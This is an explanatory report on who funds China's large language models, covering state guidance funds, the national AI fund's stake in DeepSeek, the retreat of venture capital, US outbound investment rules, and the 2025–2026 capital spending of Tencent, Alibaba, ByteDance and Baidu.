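# Who pays for China's large language models, and what it means for the AI race

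## Who builds and funds language models in China, and what changed by 2023?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. After further training on examples of good answers, it can hold a conversation, write software or work through a task. The American company OpenAI made the technology famous when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Chinese companies followed within months, and China has since become the main rival of the United States in the field. Internet companies, venture investors, stock markets and, increasingly, the state have paid for the Chinese effort. Both governments treat AI as a source of national power, so this funding also affects the pace of the rivalry and how cautious developers can be.

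### Why models cost so much

A language model consists mostly of parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers, which it uses to predict the next word from the words so far. Training finds good values for these parameters. A computer predicts the next word of a real text, measures the error, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, and repeats this over trillions of words. These calculations require compute, the processing power of specialised chips.

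Training one of the leading models of 2023 took roughly 10^25 operations. The chip most developers wanted that year, the H100 from the American company Nvidia, performs at best about 10^15 operations a second, and in practice perhaps 40% of that. At that speed, the training run needs some 800 chips for a year, or nearly 10,000 for a month. At around $30,000 each, 10,000 chips cost $300 million, which is 2.1 billion yuan at 7 yuan to the dollar, the rate used for every conversion below. Other costs include the data centre, electricity, failed experiments and the salaries of the few researchers who know how to manage such a run. Once the model is public, answering users takes more chips. A developer can rent compute instead of buying it, but then a cloud company has paid for the capital expenditure, the spending on lasting assets such as chips and buildings.

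A frontier model is one at or near the best capability reached anywhere at the time. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, Western companies still made the best-performing models at the start of 2026 and kept them closed, meaning customers could use them but not obtain their parameters. Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

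### The companies

Four internet companies can fund language models with money from their other businesses. Alibaba, which sells goods online and rents out computing power, makes the Qwen models. Tencent earns its money largely from games and the messaging app WeChat. ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, and its chatbot Doubao had 168 million monthly users, according to MERICS. Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, makes the Ernie model.

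The start-ups have no such income. Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019. MiniMax, which makes companion apps as well as models, started in Shanghai in 2021. Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi chatbot, and StepFun, whose founder came from Microsoft, both started in 2023. The two groups are not fully separate, because Alibaba had bought stakes in Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and two other model start-ups by March 2024.

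DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade shares and had bought thousands of Nvidia chips for its own research. When High-Flyer's co-founder Liang Wenfeng set up DeepSeek in 2023, the fund could supply both money and computing power, and the laboratory turned to outside investors only later.

### The state bodies

China's cabinet, the State Council, sets the general direction, most recently with the AI Plus plan of August 2025 for spreading AI through the economy. Beneath it, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy, the Ministry of Finance controls the budget, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) steers large investments. Their roles overlap. Leia Wang recounts in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that MIIT and the finance ministry created a 60 billion yuan fund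 for AI in January 2025, and that within a year the NDRC and the finance ministry had launched a 100 billion yuan venture fund. The Cyberspace Administration decides which chatbots may open to the public.

Cities and provinces matter at least as much as the ministries for funding. Many run guidance funds, which invest state money in favoured industries, often through other funds. S&P Global cites an estimate that city funds accounted for 63% of Chinese private equity deal volume between 2016 and 2022. That figure covers every industry, and factories and property make up more of it than software does, but it shows that local governments were already large investors before China's chatbot boom.

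### How private money became scarce

Start-ups without profits depend on venture capital. Fund managers collect money from limited partners, who do not choose the investments, and use it to buy stakes in young companies. The investors get their money back at the exit, when the company lists on a stock exchange or another firm buys it.

In China, dollar and yuan funds have tended to back different kinds of companies. In *Examining US Investments in China*, a note for the data company PitchBook, Navas and Gao (2023) describe dollar funds as the usual backers of internet companies that needed heavy spending before their returns were clear. These funds' limited partners often included American pension funds and universities, which cared only about profit. ByteDance, Baidu and the delivery company Meituan all took dollar money. Yuan funds preferred slower, steadier industries, and many had local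 governments as limited partners, with aims besides profit. A language-model start-up, with very high early costs and uncertain revenue, is much closer to the companies that dollar funds used to back.

Yuan funds ran into trouble first. Banks had been selling savers investment products that paid more than a deposit and passing some of the proceeds to private funds. Leia Wang calls these products the largest source of domestic private funding. On 27 April 2018, the central bank and three other regulators issued new rules on asset management (Frankie Wang, 2018). The rules barred banks from using money that savers might withdraw within months to buy stakes that take years to sell. In Gulf Times's *China private equity industry faces turbulence after debt clampdown*, an investor at the bank China Renaissance said this source of money was "basically shut". Governments and state-owned companies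 backed most of the yuan funds that raised more than 5 billion yuan in 2018, according to Caixin Global's *Private Funds Find It Harder to Raise Money as Economy Cools* (2019).

It is less clear how much of this the rules caused. Lee reported in *China's asset managers brace for 'winter' amid tightened rules* that fundraising by private equity and venture funds had already fallen 75% in the first quarter of 2018, before the final text came out. Fund managers had seen a draft the previous November, but the government was also pressing banks to cut risky lending. PitchBook's *H1 2023 Greater China Venture Report* (Stanford, Navas and colleagues, 2023) still shows 2018 as the record year for venture fundraising, and the annual total stayed above 700 billion yuan until 2021. The rules seem to have changed who supplied the yuan more than how much was raised.

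The crackdown on technology companies did wider damage. Zhang, in *A timeline of China's 32-month Big Tech crackdown*, dates its start to November 2020, when regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, though people usually date it to 2021. The $37 billion (259 billion yuan) sale would have been the largest ever, according to Lau (2021) in *The year since Beijing canceled the world's biggest IPO*. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan for anticompetitive behaviour, then turned to Tencent and Meituan. Most investors thought the campaign ended with fines of 7.12 billion yuan for Ant and 2.99 billion for Tencent, which Fortune (2023) reported in July of that year. By then ChatGPT had been out for eight months, and the companies best able to pay for a Chinese equivalent had spent the previous two and a half years wary of their own government.

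*When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, summarises their study *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship*. The study compared online markets that fell under China's 2021 antitrust guidelines for platforms with markets that did not, before and after the guidelines appeared. Venture investment and the number of new start-ups both fell in the regulated markets relative to the others. If the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, the difference is the effect of the policy. Regulators had hoped that restricting the largest platforms would make room for new companies, but the study found no sign of this. The result provides little direct evidence about AI. Some of the money that left shopping and delivery apps may have moved to industries the guidelines did not cover, which would widen the measured gap without reducing total investment.

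The crackdown also made it harder for investors to cash out through American stock listings. The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021. Within days the cyberspace regulator opened a security investigation, and app stores soon removed Didi's apps. Didi left the exchange in June 2022, and a month later the regulator fined it 8.026 billion yuan, according to the South China Morning Post. Chinese companies also risked expulsion from American exchanges under the US Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, because of a dispute over access to their audits. Navas and Gao count around 18 venture-backed Chinese listings a year in the United States from 2018 to 2021, and three in 2022. Such listings remained legal, and the self-driving company WeRide went public there in October 2024, but Tng (2026), in *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market*, notes that it raised only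 $120 million (0.84 billion yuan) at a valuation of $4.3 billion (30 billion yuan).

### The American order on investment

The US government then moved to restrict investors. On 9 August, Biden (2023) issued an executive order, *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, instructing the Treasury to write rules that would ban some American investments in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI, and require notice of others. The order banned nothing by itself, and the power to undo a deal covers only transactions made after the Treasury's rules took effect on 2 January 2025. Navas and Gao misread the order when they wrote, a month after it was issued, that any deal closed after 9 August would be void.

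Americans may not invest in Chinese development of an AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations, and must report an investment if the figure is above 10^23, according to the US Treasury Department's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)* (2024). Investment in systems for some uses is banned however much computation their training took. Publicly traded shares are exempt, so an American fund can buy stock in a listed Chinese model company whose private funding round it could not have joined. Limited partners may invest up to $2 million (14 million yuan) in a fund, or more if its managers agree by contract to keep the money out of restricted deals. Congress wrote the outbound investment programme into law in December 2025, and new Treasury rules are due by March 2027, according to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound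 Investment Security Program* (2026).

Leia Wang argues that the order worked well before it had legal force, because many international firms split off their Chinese arms, shrank them or left China in anticipation. That is plausible for late 2023 and 2024, but it cannot explain the earlier retreat. Sequoia Capital, among the best-known American investors in China, announced in the first half of 2023 that it would separate its Chinese business, before Biden signed the order.

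### The size of the retreat

By Leia Wang's account, deals with a foreign investor made up 54.8% of Chinese venture deal value in 2018 and roughly 20% in 2023. Stanford and colleagues give the same share for January to June 2023, in a region that includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. These percentages can overstate how much foreigners invested, because they count the whole value of any deal a foreigner joined, however small the foreigner's part. Ant's $14 billion (98 billion yuan) round alone accounts for about a fifth of the 2018 foreign-involved total. By number of deals, foreigners took part in about 16% in 2018 and 10% in the first half of 2023. They had always joined only a minority of deals, but these included the biggest rounds.

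| Billion yuan | 2018 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised by venture funds, Greater China (Stanford and colleagues) | 920 | 771 | 370 | 196 (January–June) |
| Venture deals with a foreign investor, Greater China (Stanford and colleagues) | 460 | 384 | 122 | 31 (January–June) |
| All venture deals in Chinese AI companies (Tng) | 125 | 163 | 85 | 55 |

The steepest fall came in 2022, after the crackdown and the Didi affair but before the American order. That year, cities also locked down against Covid, the property market sank, and technology shares fell around the world. Nobody has convincingly separated the effects of these causes.

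For AI alone, Tng puts the foreign share of deal value at 9–10% at its height between 2018 and 2021, 3.7% in 2023 and 7.1% in 2025. Navas and Gao must be using a different measure, because they find 53 billion yuan of AI deals with an American participant in 2018, which would be over 40% of Tng's total for that year. The level of foreign involvement in Chinese AI is therefore uncertain, but on either measure it had fallen by more than half by 2023.

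Dollar funds shrank even more, from nearly 14% of all fundraising in 2021 to 1.3% in the first quarter of 2025, according to figures from the Chinese consultancy Zero2IPO in Shi's *Dollar funds driving China VC charge* (2025). A single quarter is limited evidence, and by that summer at least six firms, including a backer of Moonshot, were raising new dollar funds worth more than 14 billion yuan in total. Private yuan investors did not take their place. Axios' *China's venture capital collapse* (2024) described domestic funds retreating alongside foreign ones. Preqin's *Greater China VC mega deals driven by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) found technology companies and state-backed funds filling the gap. State capital supplied 82% of all new money from limited partners in 2024, according to Leia Wang's figures.

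### The launches of 2023

The rush to build language models began in the worst market for Chinese start-ups in years. Baidu announced its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, and the Tsinghua group behind Zhipu released the open-weight ChatGLM-6B the same month. Alibaba presented its first Qwen model in April. Baichuan, whose founder had earlier created the search engine Sogou, released its first model in June. The Chinese press called the rush a "war of a hundred models."

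The Cyberspace Administration moved nearly as fast, publishing draft rules for generative AI in April and final ones in July. The rules require public chatbots and their underlying models to pass an official review, which MERICS calls a licensing regime in all but name. The first approvals came in August, for Ernie Bot and ten other models. In November, Yi-34B, from the start-up 01.AI, topped an international ranking of open models, then drew criticism for how its developers had credited the architecture of Llama 2, a model from the American company Meta. DeepSeek released its first models that month, with funding from High-Flyer.

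## How does state money reach the companies?

Chinese cities help AI companies directly with cheap offices, tax breaks and contributions to computing bills. But a model developer that needs billions of yuan has to sell shares, and the state usually buys shares in young companies through guidance funds. Officials like these funds because a good investment returns the money with a profit, and because other investors can contribute, which makes a small budget go further. Governments and their partners have committed 7.7 trillion yuan to guidance funds over two decades, according to Wang, and nearly a quarter of the money between 2000 and 2023 went to companies connected with AI. Very little of that can have gone to chatbots, because the language-model rush only began in 2023.

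### From a plan to a shareholding

The government first publishes its priorities. After the State Council announced AI Plus in August 2025, MIIT and seven other government bodies issued a plan in January 2026 for applying it to manufacturing. The plan called for three to five general-purpose models to be deeply integrated into industry and for advances in high-end training chips, according to the Hong Kong newswire 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】工信部等八部門：推動3-5個通用大模型在製造業深度應用* (2026). The eight bodies also told the national AI fund to line up more good projects and bring in private investors.

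The finance ministry sets up national investment funds with the agency responsible for each policy area. It created the national AI fund with MIIT, the national venture capital guidance fund with the NDRC, and the China Internet Investment Fund, which dates from 2017, with the Cyberspace Administration.

Managers of national funds rarely choose companies themselves. Wang found that they usually pass the money to regional funds or private venture firms, which know the industry and can raise more money from other investors. The national fund becomes a limited partner in the regional or venture fund. The venture firm earns a yearly fee and a share of any profit, and it picks companies within limits that the state investors wrote into the contract. A company receives cash only at the last step, when one of the funds buys its newly issued shares.

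A 20 billion yuan AI fund that Guangzhou launched in April 2026 shows how layers of funds multiply money. The city may supply at most 35% of the total, and the city and its districts together at most 40%, according to Macao News' *Guangzhou launches 20-billion yuan fund to become global AI leader*. Every 35 yuan from the city therefore needs at least 65 from other sources. If two layers of funds had these terms, one yuan at the top would become at least eight yuan at the bottom (1 ÷ 0.35²). But if the other 65 yuan come from a state-owned company or a neighbouring city's fund, state bodies have only pooled their own money.

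### The national funds

The government created the Big Fund, the oldest of the large national funds, in 2014 to build a domestic chip industry. Its first phase, of 138.7 billion yuan, backed the chip manufacturer SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and equipment suppliers such as NAURA. A second phase of 204 billion yuan followed in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024. Wang connects the second phase with AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and the third with ChatGPT. American sanctions explain the timing at least as well. The second phase came a few months after the United States cut the telecoms company Huawei off from its American suppliers, and the third came after it restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

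Big Fund III supplied 60 billion of the national AI fund's 60.06 billion yuan as its only limited partner, for a term of 13 years, according to 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a survey of state investors from a Chinese social media account. A total for state support that adds Big Fund III's 344 billion yuan to the AI fund's 60 billion therefore counts the 60 billion twice.

Wang describes the AI fund's remit as early-stage companies along the whole chain from computing power to robots, but its best-known holdings don't fit the early-stage description well. It has bought into DeepSeek at a valuation of 350 billion yuan, Moonshot at $35 billion (245 billion yuan), and Kling, the video-model business of the short-video company Kuaishou, at about 123 billion yuan. It bought these stakes directly, without the usual chain of regional and private managers.

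Officials and journalists use two figures for the national venture capital guidance fund, one ten times the other. Nover reported in *China announces a state-backed AI fund* that the head of the NDRC announced in March 2025 a fund that would bring in $138 billion over 20 years. That is the dollar equivalent of a one trillion yuan target, which includes money that local governments and private firms are supposed to add. When the fund started at the end of 2025, the central government itself committed 100 billion yuan.

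Wang gives the registered size of the three regional funds, for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, as roughly 30 to 47 billion yuan each. That puts their total between about 107 and 124 billion, only slightly more than the central contribution. The funds beneath them would have to raise the other 900 billion or so. Two layers of funds on Guangzhou's terms would nearly achieve that, provided the outside investors contribute. The regional funds have signed more than 25 deals, but these also cover chips, quantum technology and drugs.

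| Fund | Started | Committed, billion yuan | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, phase one | 2014 | 138.7 | Chip makers and their suppliers |
| China Internet Investment Fund | 2017 | 100 planned, 30.1 paid in | Internet, AI and chip companies |
| Big Fund, phase two | 2019 | 204 | Chip makers and their suppliers |
| Big Fund, phase three | 2024 | 344, including 60 for the national AI fund | Chip equipment, AI chips |
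| National AI fund | 2025 | 60, from Big Fund III | AI companies of all kinds |
| National venture capital guidance fund | 2025 | 100 from the centre, 1,000 hoped for in all | Young companies in several technologies |

The China Internet Investment Fund is much smaller than the Big Fund but has backed more model developers than the national AI fund is known to have backed. 战投观察 counts 100 companies in the fund's portfolio, at least 36 of them in AI, including 13 chip designers and six makers of large models. One of the six is ShengShu, which makes video models. Reuters' *Chinese startup ShengShu raises 2 billion yuan to advance artificial general intelligence* confirms that the fund joined the company's April 2026 funding round. The regulator that approves chatbots also sponsors the fund, which owns shares in some of their developers.

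### The route to DeepSeek

DeepSeek's first sale of shares to outsiders, in June 2026, is an example of how state money reaches the companies. In 2024 the finance ministry, local governments and state banks put money into Big Fund III, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 經濟通 in *【ＡＩ】國家大基金據報洽談領投DeepSeek首輪融資，估值或達450億美元* (2026). Big Fund III committed 60 billion yuan, a little over a sixth of its capital, to the national AI fund. The national AI fund then paid DeepSeek about 980 million yuan for 0.28% of the company.

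Paying 0.98 billion yuan for 0.28% of DeepSeek implies that the whole company is worth 350 billion yuan (0.98 billion ÷ 0.0028). Because the 0.28% is rounded, the implied value could be anywhere from 344 to 356 billion. A second transaction implies about the same value. Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker, told its stock exchange that a fund in which its subsidiary had invested paid 2.90 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion*, calculates that this purchase values DeepSeek at 350.88 billion yuan.

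DeepSeek's valuation of 350 billion yuan already includes the 51 billion yuan it raised, according to *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) from the business news service Caixin (财新网). The business database Qichacha put the valuation at 400 billion yuan, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek完成約510億A輪融資，投資方包括國家AI產業基金和騰訊等* (2026). That is almost exactly the sum of the other two figures, but adding them would count the new money twice.

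The state's part in this round was smaller than advance reports suggested. In May the Financial Times reported that the Big Fund was in talks to lead it, and an Indonesian newspaper article, *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026), presented the Big Fund's investment as already made. The national AI fund invested instead and supplied about 2% of the money. According to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek完成首輪融資 估值在中國AI新創企業中最高*, a Taiwanese account of Wall Street Journal reporting, the AI fund was allowed to invest directly in the company, while other outside investors had to join through a partnership managed by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, and received no votes.

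DeepSeek has since sold more shares. Its registered capital rose from 16.4 million to 19.9 million yuan in November, according to *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* on the technology site IT之家. If the AI fund bought no more shares, its stake has shrunk from 0.28% to about 0.23%. At the new valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, that stake is worth about 1.4 billion yuan on paper, a gain of over 40% in five months.

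### Promised money and paid money

Announcements about state funds almost always give the committed sum, which is what investors have promised. Fund managers collect the money as they find investments, so the disbursed sum, which is what companies have received, can lag for years. The China Internet Investment Fund is in its tenth year, and its investors have paid in less than a third of the planned 100 billion yuan.

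战投观察 searched company registrations and press reports and found about 16 investments by the national AI fund as of October 2026, ten of them in the registry. The sums it could trace came to about 5.4 billion yuan, or 9% of the fund, 21 months in. Venture funds usually invest most of their capital in the first four or five years, and at that pace the fund would have invested a third or more by then.

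The count comes from a weak source, but Caixin's reporting supports part of it. Caixin lists three disclosed direct investments, in DeepSeek, Moonshot and Kling. Its figures for DeepSeek (980 million yuan) and Kling (1.4 billion) match the survey's and total 2.38 billion. The survey is the only source for the remaining 3 billion or so. At MIIT's press conference on 19 October, Wei Wei, head of its science and technology department, said the fund had invested in a number of high-quality projects but gave no names or sums.

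The company registry does not show how much an investor paid either, because it records registered capital, a nominal amount that can be far below the price of the shares. According to 每日经济新闻's *快手：国家人工智能基金向北京可灵注入现金资本14亿元* (2026), the AI fund agreed to pay 1.4 billion yuan for 1.14% of Kling and acquired 1,097,518 yuan of registered capital, less than 0.1% of the payment. The price is public because Kling's parent company is listed in Hong Kong and had to publish the deal.

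So 5.4 billion yuan is best read as a minimum. The largest missing figure is the AI fund's investment in Moonshot. The survey lists the fund as lead investor in a round of more than $3.5 billion (24.5 billion yuan), while Caixin reports only that it took part, and neither gives the amount it invested. If the fund did lead the round, its share could exceed everything else in the count. Even so, nothing on record suggests that the fund has spent close to 60 billion yuan. 中国证券报's *工信部：推动人工智能基金汇聚金融“活水” 《促进中小企业发展“十五五”规划》将于近期发布* (2026) reports that in August MIIT vice-minister Xin Guobin was still calling for it to invest more.

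### What the cities want

Local funds are older and more numerous than the national ones. Beijing set up a 10 billion yuan AI fund at the end of 2023. Shanghai followed in 2024 with 22.5 billion yuan for AI, alongside a larger fund for chips. Since 2023, Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, has grouped its investments under three funds, each with a target of 100 billion yuan, which cover all the industries it favours. The headline sums can also overstate how much goes to AI. According to Macao News, state-owned enterprises in Guangzhou manage nearly 200 funds worth over 160 billion yuan that have AI as a main focus, but a fund with several main focuses may have put most of its money into the others.

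A city invests for jobs, tax revenue and a local industry as well as profit, so its contract with a fund manager often includes a reinvestment ratio. If the city puts in 100 million yuan at a ratio of 1.5, the manager must invest 150 million in companies that are in the city or agree to open something there. These terms suit a chip factory or a robot maker, which hires thousands of people and stays in place. A model developer has a few hundred well-paid researchers and can use computers in another province, so it offers a city mostly prestige and an office. Macao News lists three chip firms, Cambricon, CanSemi and Unisoc, among Guangzhou's past investments, and the city's plan for 2030 includes hundreds of specialised industry models but does not mention a frontier model.

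Cities compete for the famous model start-ups. In March 2025 Zhipu, a Beijing company, announced funding from state-linked investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu within a few weeks. The money came with expectations from all three local governments. The State Council had tried to curb this kind of bidding two months earlier, when it told governments not to create funds to lure companies and encouraged them to lower or drop their reinvestment ratios.

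### Telecom companies and banks

Some state money never passes through a guidance fund. China Mobile, the country's largest phone operator, runs its own 26 billion yuan investment fund. 战投观察 counts 58 holdings, about 43 of them in AI, quantum technology and robotics. China Mobile also buys from many of these companies. It invested in one quantum computing firm that already supplied its cloud business, and the two then started joint research.

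The operators also invest directly. When DeepSeek raised a second round in November 2026, China Mobile's investment arm took 7.65% of the partnership through which outsiders invested, and China Telecom joined as well, according to IT之家. If the partners paid in proportion to their shares, China Mobile paid about 8 billion of the roughly 105 billion yuan raised, more than everything the survey could trace to the national AI fund. State capital supplied over a fifth of the round, according to *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal (世界新聞網). Some state investors stayed out because they would not join the partnership.

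Banks hold part of the Big Fund, but they mainly make loans, which are a poor fit for young model companies. A bank earns a few per cent a year on a loan and can lose the whole amount if the borrower fails, so it wants collateral such as buildings and machines. A model developer's main assets are its researchers and a set of parameters that may be out of date in a year. Data-centre operators, chip factories and established internet companies can borrow much more easily.

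The government has tried to get banks to take more risk. In April 2024 the central bank offered 500 billion yuan of cheap credit for technology lending. A bank that made a qualifying loan could borrow 60% of the amount at 1.75% interest. The central bank raised the total to 800 billion yuan in May 2025. The program also covers new equipment for ordinary factories, and banks still bear the loss if a borrower defaults. Regulators have also let the big banks' investment arms buy shares in unlisted companies in more cities, expanding the list in September 2024 from Shanghai alone to 18 cities. In January 2025 Bank of China promised at least one trillion yuan over five years for the AI industry. That total includes loans, share purchases, bonds and insurance for businesses from chips to robots, so it is a poor guide to how much a model developer could borrow.

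### Why patient capital is often impatient

Chinese officials call money from state funds "patient capital", meaning that it can wait years for a profit. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Xi Jinping urged financial firms to invest early, in small companies and for the long term. Guidance funds nominally run for 15 to 20 years, but according to Wang their horizons are much shorter in practice because they delegate investment to others. A national fund may be able to wait 20 years, but the private firm that invests for it typically runs a fund of seven to ten years, has to sell its holdings before that fund closes, and needs early successes to raise the next one. A mayor may also move to another post after three or four years.

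Return targets add to the pressure. The Guangzhou fund has to meet a minimum yearly return of 4%. That would be modest as an average over ten years, but a venture fund normally loses money on paper at first because failures show up before successes. In January 2025 the State Council advised against judging a fund by a single project or a single year. Guangzhou can follow that advice only if it averages the 4% over the fund's life. A manager who has to reach 4% every year will prefer companies that are close to listing.

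Buy-back clauses shorten the investment horizon further by letting an investor require the company, or sometimes its founder, to repurchase the shares if some event, usually a stock-market listing, has not happened by a set date. The investor's stake then works much like a loan. The national AI fund received such rights when it invested in Kling, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026). Kling had pledged in July to list within five years, 每日经济新闻 reported. If the rights depend on that pledge, as is usual, the fund, which has a 13-year life, could ask for its money back in 2031.

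Private investors also seek redemption rights. Charoen Pokphand Robot, part of a Thai conglomerate, received them alongside the AI fund, and so did the companies that bought into Kling in October, according to CNA's *Kuaishou's Kling AI unit completes a near $3 billion funding round*. These clauses are common in Chinese venture investing, and state funds have adopted them. They matter more in a state fund only because it was set up to wait when other investors would not.

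Some state funds have held their investments for years. The China Internet Investment Fund led a 600 million yuan round in the speech-recognition company Unisound in July 2018 and kept its stake until the company listed in Hong Kong seven years later. It invested in the robot maker Unitree in 2022 and added money in 2024 and 2025, before the company listed in 2026. Both are successes from a portfolio of 100, and it is easier for a fund to be patient with investments that succeed.

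### What the 90% figure measures

State-affiliated investors supplied just under 79% of the capital committed to Chinese private equity in 2021 and more than 90% in 2025, according to figures Chen cites from the data provider Zerone. These figures cover only private equity commitments, so they don't show that the state pays for nine-tenths of Chinese AI.

The tally covers commitments to investment funds in all industries. It leaves out what Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance spend from their own revenue, what companies raise on the stock market, and what founders and corporations invest directly. For example, 世界新聞網 reports that about 20 billion of the 51 billion yuan in DeepSeek's first round came from Liang, 10 billion from Tencent and 5 billion from the battery maker CATL, none of which the tally would include.

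The state share can also rise without any increase in state money. If state investors commit 79 yuan and private investors 21, the state share is 79%. If private investors then commit only 8 yuan and the state sum stays the same, the share rises to 79 ÷ 87, or 91%. Private investors did retreat in these years, which probably explains part of the increase. A higher state share also doesn't necessarily mean that the state picks the companies, since private managers choose many of the investments made with state money.

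Deal counts support the view that the state's role has grown. PitchBook found fewer than ten AI deals a year with a government-linked investor before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to the Indonesian article. These counts don't measure amounts, because a deal counts the same whether the state put in 1% or 90%. *Full Stack* (2025), by the American research institute RAND, attributes most of the growth in Chinese AI to private technology companies, with additional support from the state. Total funding for Chinese AI passed 300 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026). The 5.4 billion yuan traced to the national AI fund over 21 months is less than 2% of that.

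## How much is being spent, and how does it compare with the United States?

Most of the money behind Chinese AI comes from a few internet companies. They pay for chips and data centres out of profits from shopping, games and advertising, and in 2026 they also began to draw heavily on savings, loans and share sales. From July to September 2026, Tencent and Alibaba spent a combined 131.9 billion yuan on capital expenditure, according to 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI，资本开支双双激增* (2026). That is more than twice the 60 billion yuan in the national AI fund.

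### What each company spends

Tencent's capital expenditure rose from about 24 billion yuan in 2023 to 77 billion in 2024, then barely grew in 2025, to 79.2 billion. Tencent's *Announcement of the Results* (2026) reports 31.9 billion yuan for the first quarter of 2026 and 52.8 billion for the second. In the third quarter Tencent spent 81.4 billion, more than in all of 2025. Analysts had expected 55.4 billion, according to 世界新聞網's *AI建設大增 騰訊自由現金流擴至負691億人民幣*. The totals include land, offices and intellectual property as well as servers, so AI does not account for all of the spending, though it probably accounts for most of the increase.

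Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend more than 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. This was more than it had spent on both in the previous ten years, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026), so it had spent an average of less than 38 billion a year in that decade. Its capital expenditure was 126 billion yuan in the financial year to March 2026, 67.7 billion from April to June and 50.5 billion from July to September.

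Those figures add up to 244 billion yuan in 18 months, or 64% of the pledge at about the halfway point. If Alibaba kept up the pace of the last two quarters, it would reach 380 billion in spring 2027, well ahead of schedule. The sum includes some spending outside AI and cloud infrastructure, but probably not much. In the four quarters to September 2025, Alibaba (2025) put about 120 billion yuan into those two areas.

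ByteDance is privately held and does not publish its capital expenditure, so every figure for it comes from unnamed sources. Two of them told the Financial Times that it spent about 150 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025). Bloomberg's sources put its capital expenditure that year at about $25 billion (175 billion yuan).

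Plans for 2026 vary much more. In December 2025 ByteDance intended to spend 160 billion yuan. By early May it had raised the budget by at least 25%, to more than 200 billion, partly because memory chips had become more expensive, according to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the company was discussing spending as much as $70 billion, and one source gave a range of 400 to 500 billion yuan. *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026), which carried the Bloomberg story with the sum in Singapore dollars, adds that ByteDance revises its figures at least every quarter. The company had also discussed spending roughly $100 billion (700 billion yuan) in 2027 if business went well.

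Baidu operates on a much smaller scale. In the third quarter of 2025 its business brought in 1.26 billion yuan of cash, but it was 2.15 billion short after paying for its investments, which implies capital expenditure of about 3.4 billion (*Baidu Q3 Earnings & Revenues Beat Estimates Despite Y/Y Decline*, 2025). A year later Baidu (2026) reported quarterly operating cash of 2.8 billion yuan, enough to cover about three days of Tencent's capital expenditure. Baidu can also draw on its savings, which stood at 296 billion yuan of cash and investments in September 2025.

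### How the companies pay

Free cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in, minus what it pays for lasting assets. When it is negative, the company has to use savings, borrow or sell shares. Alibaba's free cash flow fell from 73.9 billion yuan in the year to March 2025 to minus 46.6 billion the following year, according to Alibaba (2026). AI was only part of the reason, because Alibaba was also fighting a price war over one-hour deliveries. Free cash flow was still positive in the last quarter of 2025, but it was minus 44.7 billion yuan in April to June 2026 and minus 34.5 billion in July to September. Alibaba attributed both shortfalls to the cost of cloud infrastructure, partly offset in the second quarter of the two by smaller losses on quick deliveries.

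In August 2026 Alibaba sold new shares for 80 billion Hong Kong dollars, or about 70 billion yuan. The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* reports that the money will go to computing infrastructure and AI data centres. It would cover a little over three months of capital expenditure at the recent pace. Alibaba had 474.5 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of June, 46 billion less than three months earlier.

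Profits from the older businesses fund the new ones. From July to September, Alibaba's shopping division made an adjusted profit of 38.9 billion yuan, according to 饶. The cloud division made 8.8 billion. The division that develops the Qwen models and apps lost 10.5 billion on revenue of 4.4 billion, partly because answering users takes compute. Chief executive Eddie Wu expects spending to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028 and free cash flow to be positive after that, although new export controls on chips may lead the company to cut its plans.

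Tencent's free cash flow first turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, at minus 13.8 billion yuan, and then fell to minus 69.1 billion in the third. am730's *騰訊第三季純利升0.8% 資本開支按年擴大逾5倍* reports that the business brought in only 2.6 billion yuan of cash in the third quarter, while Tencent paid out 65.1 billion for capital expenditure, 4.6 billion for media content and 2.0 billion for leases.

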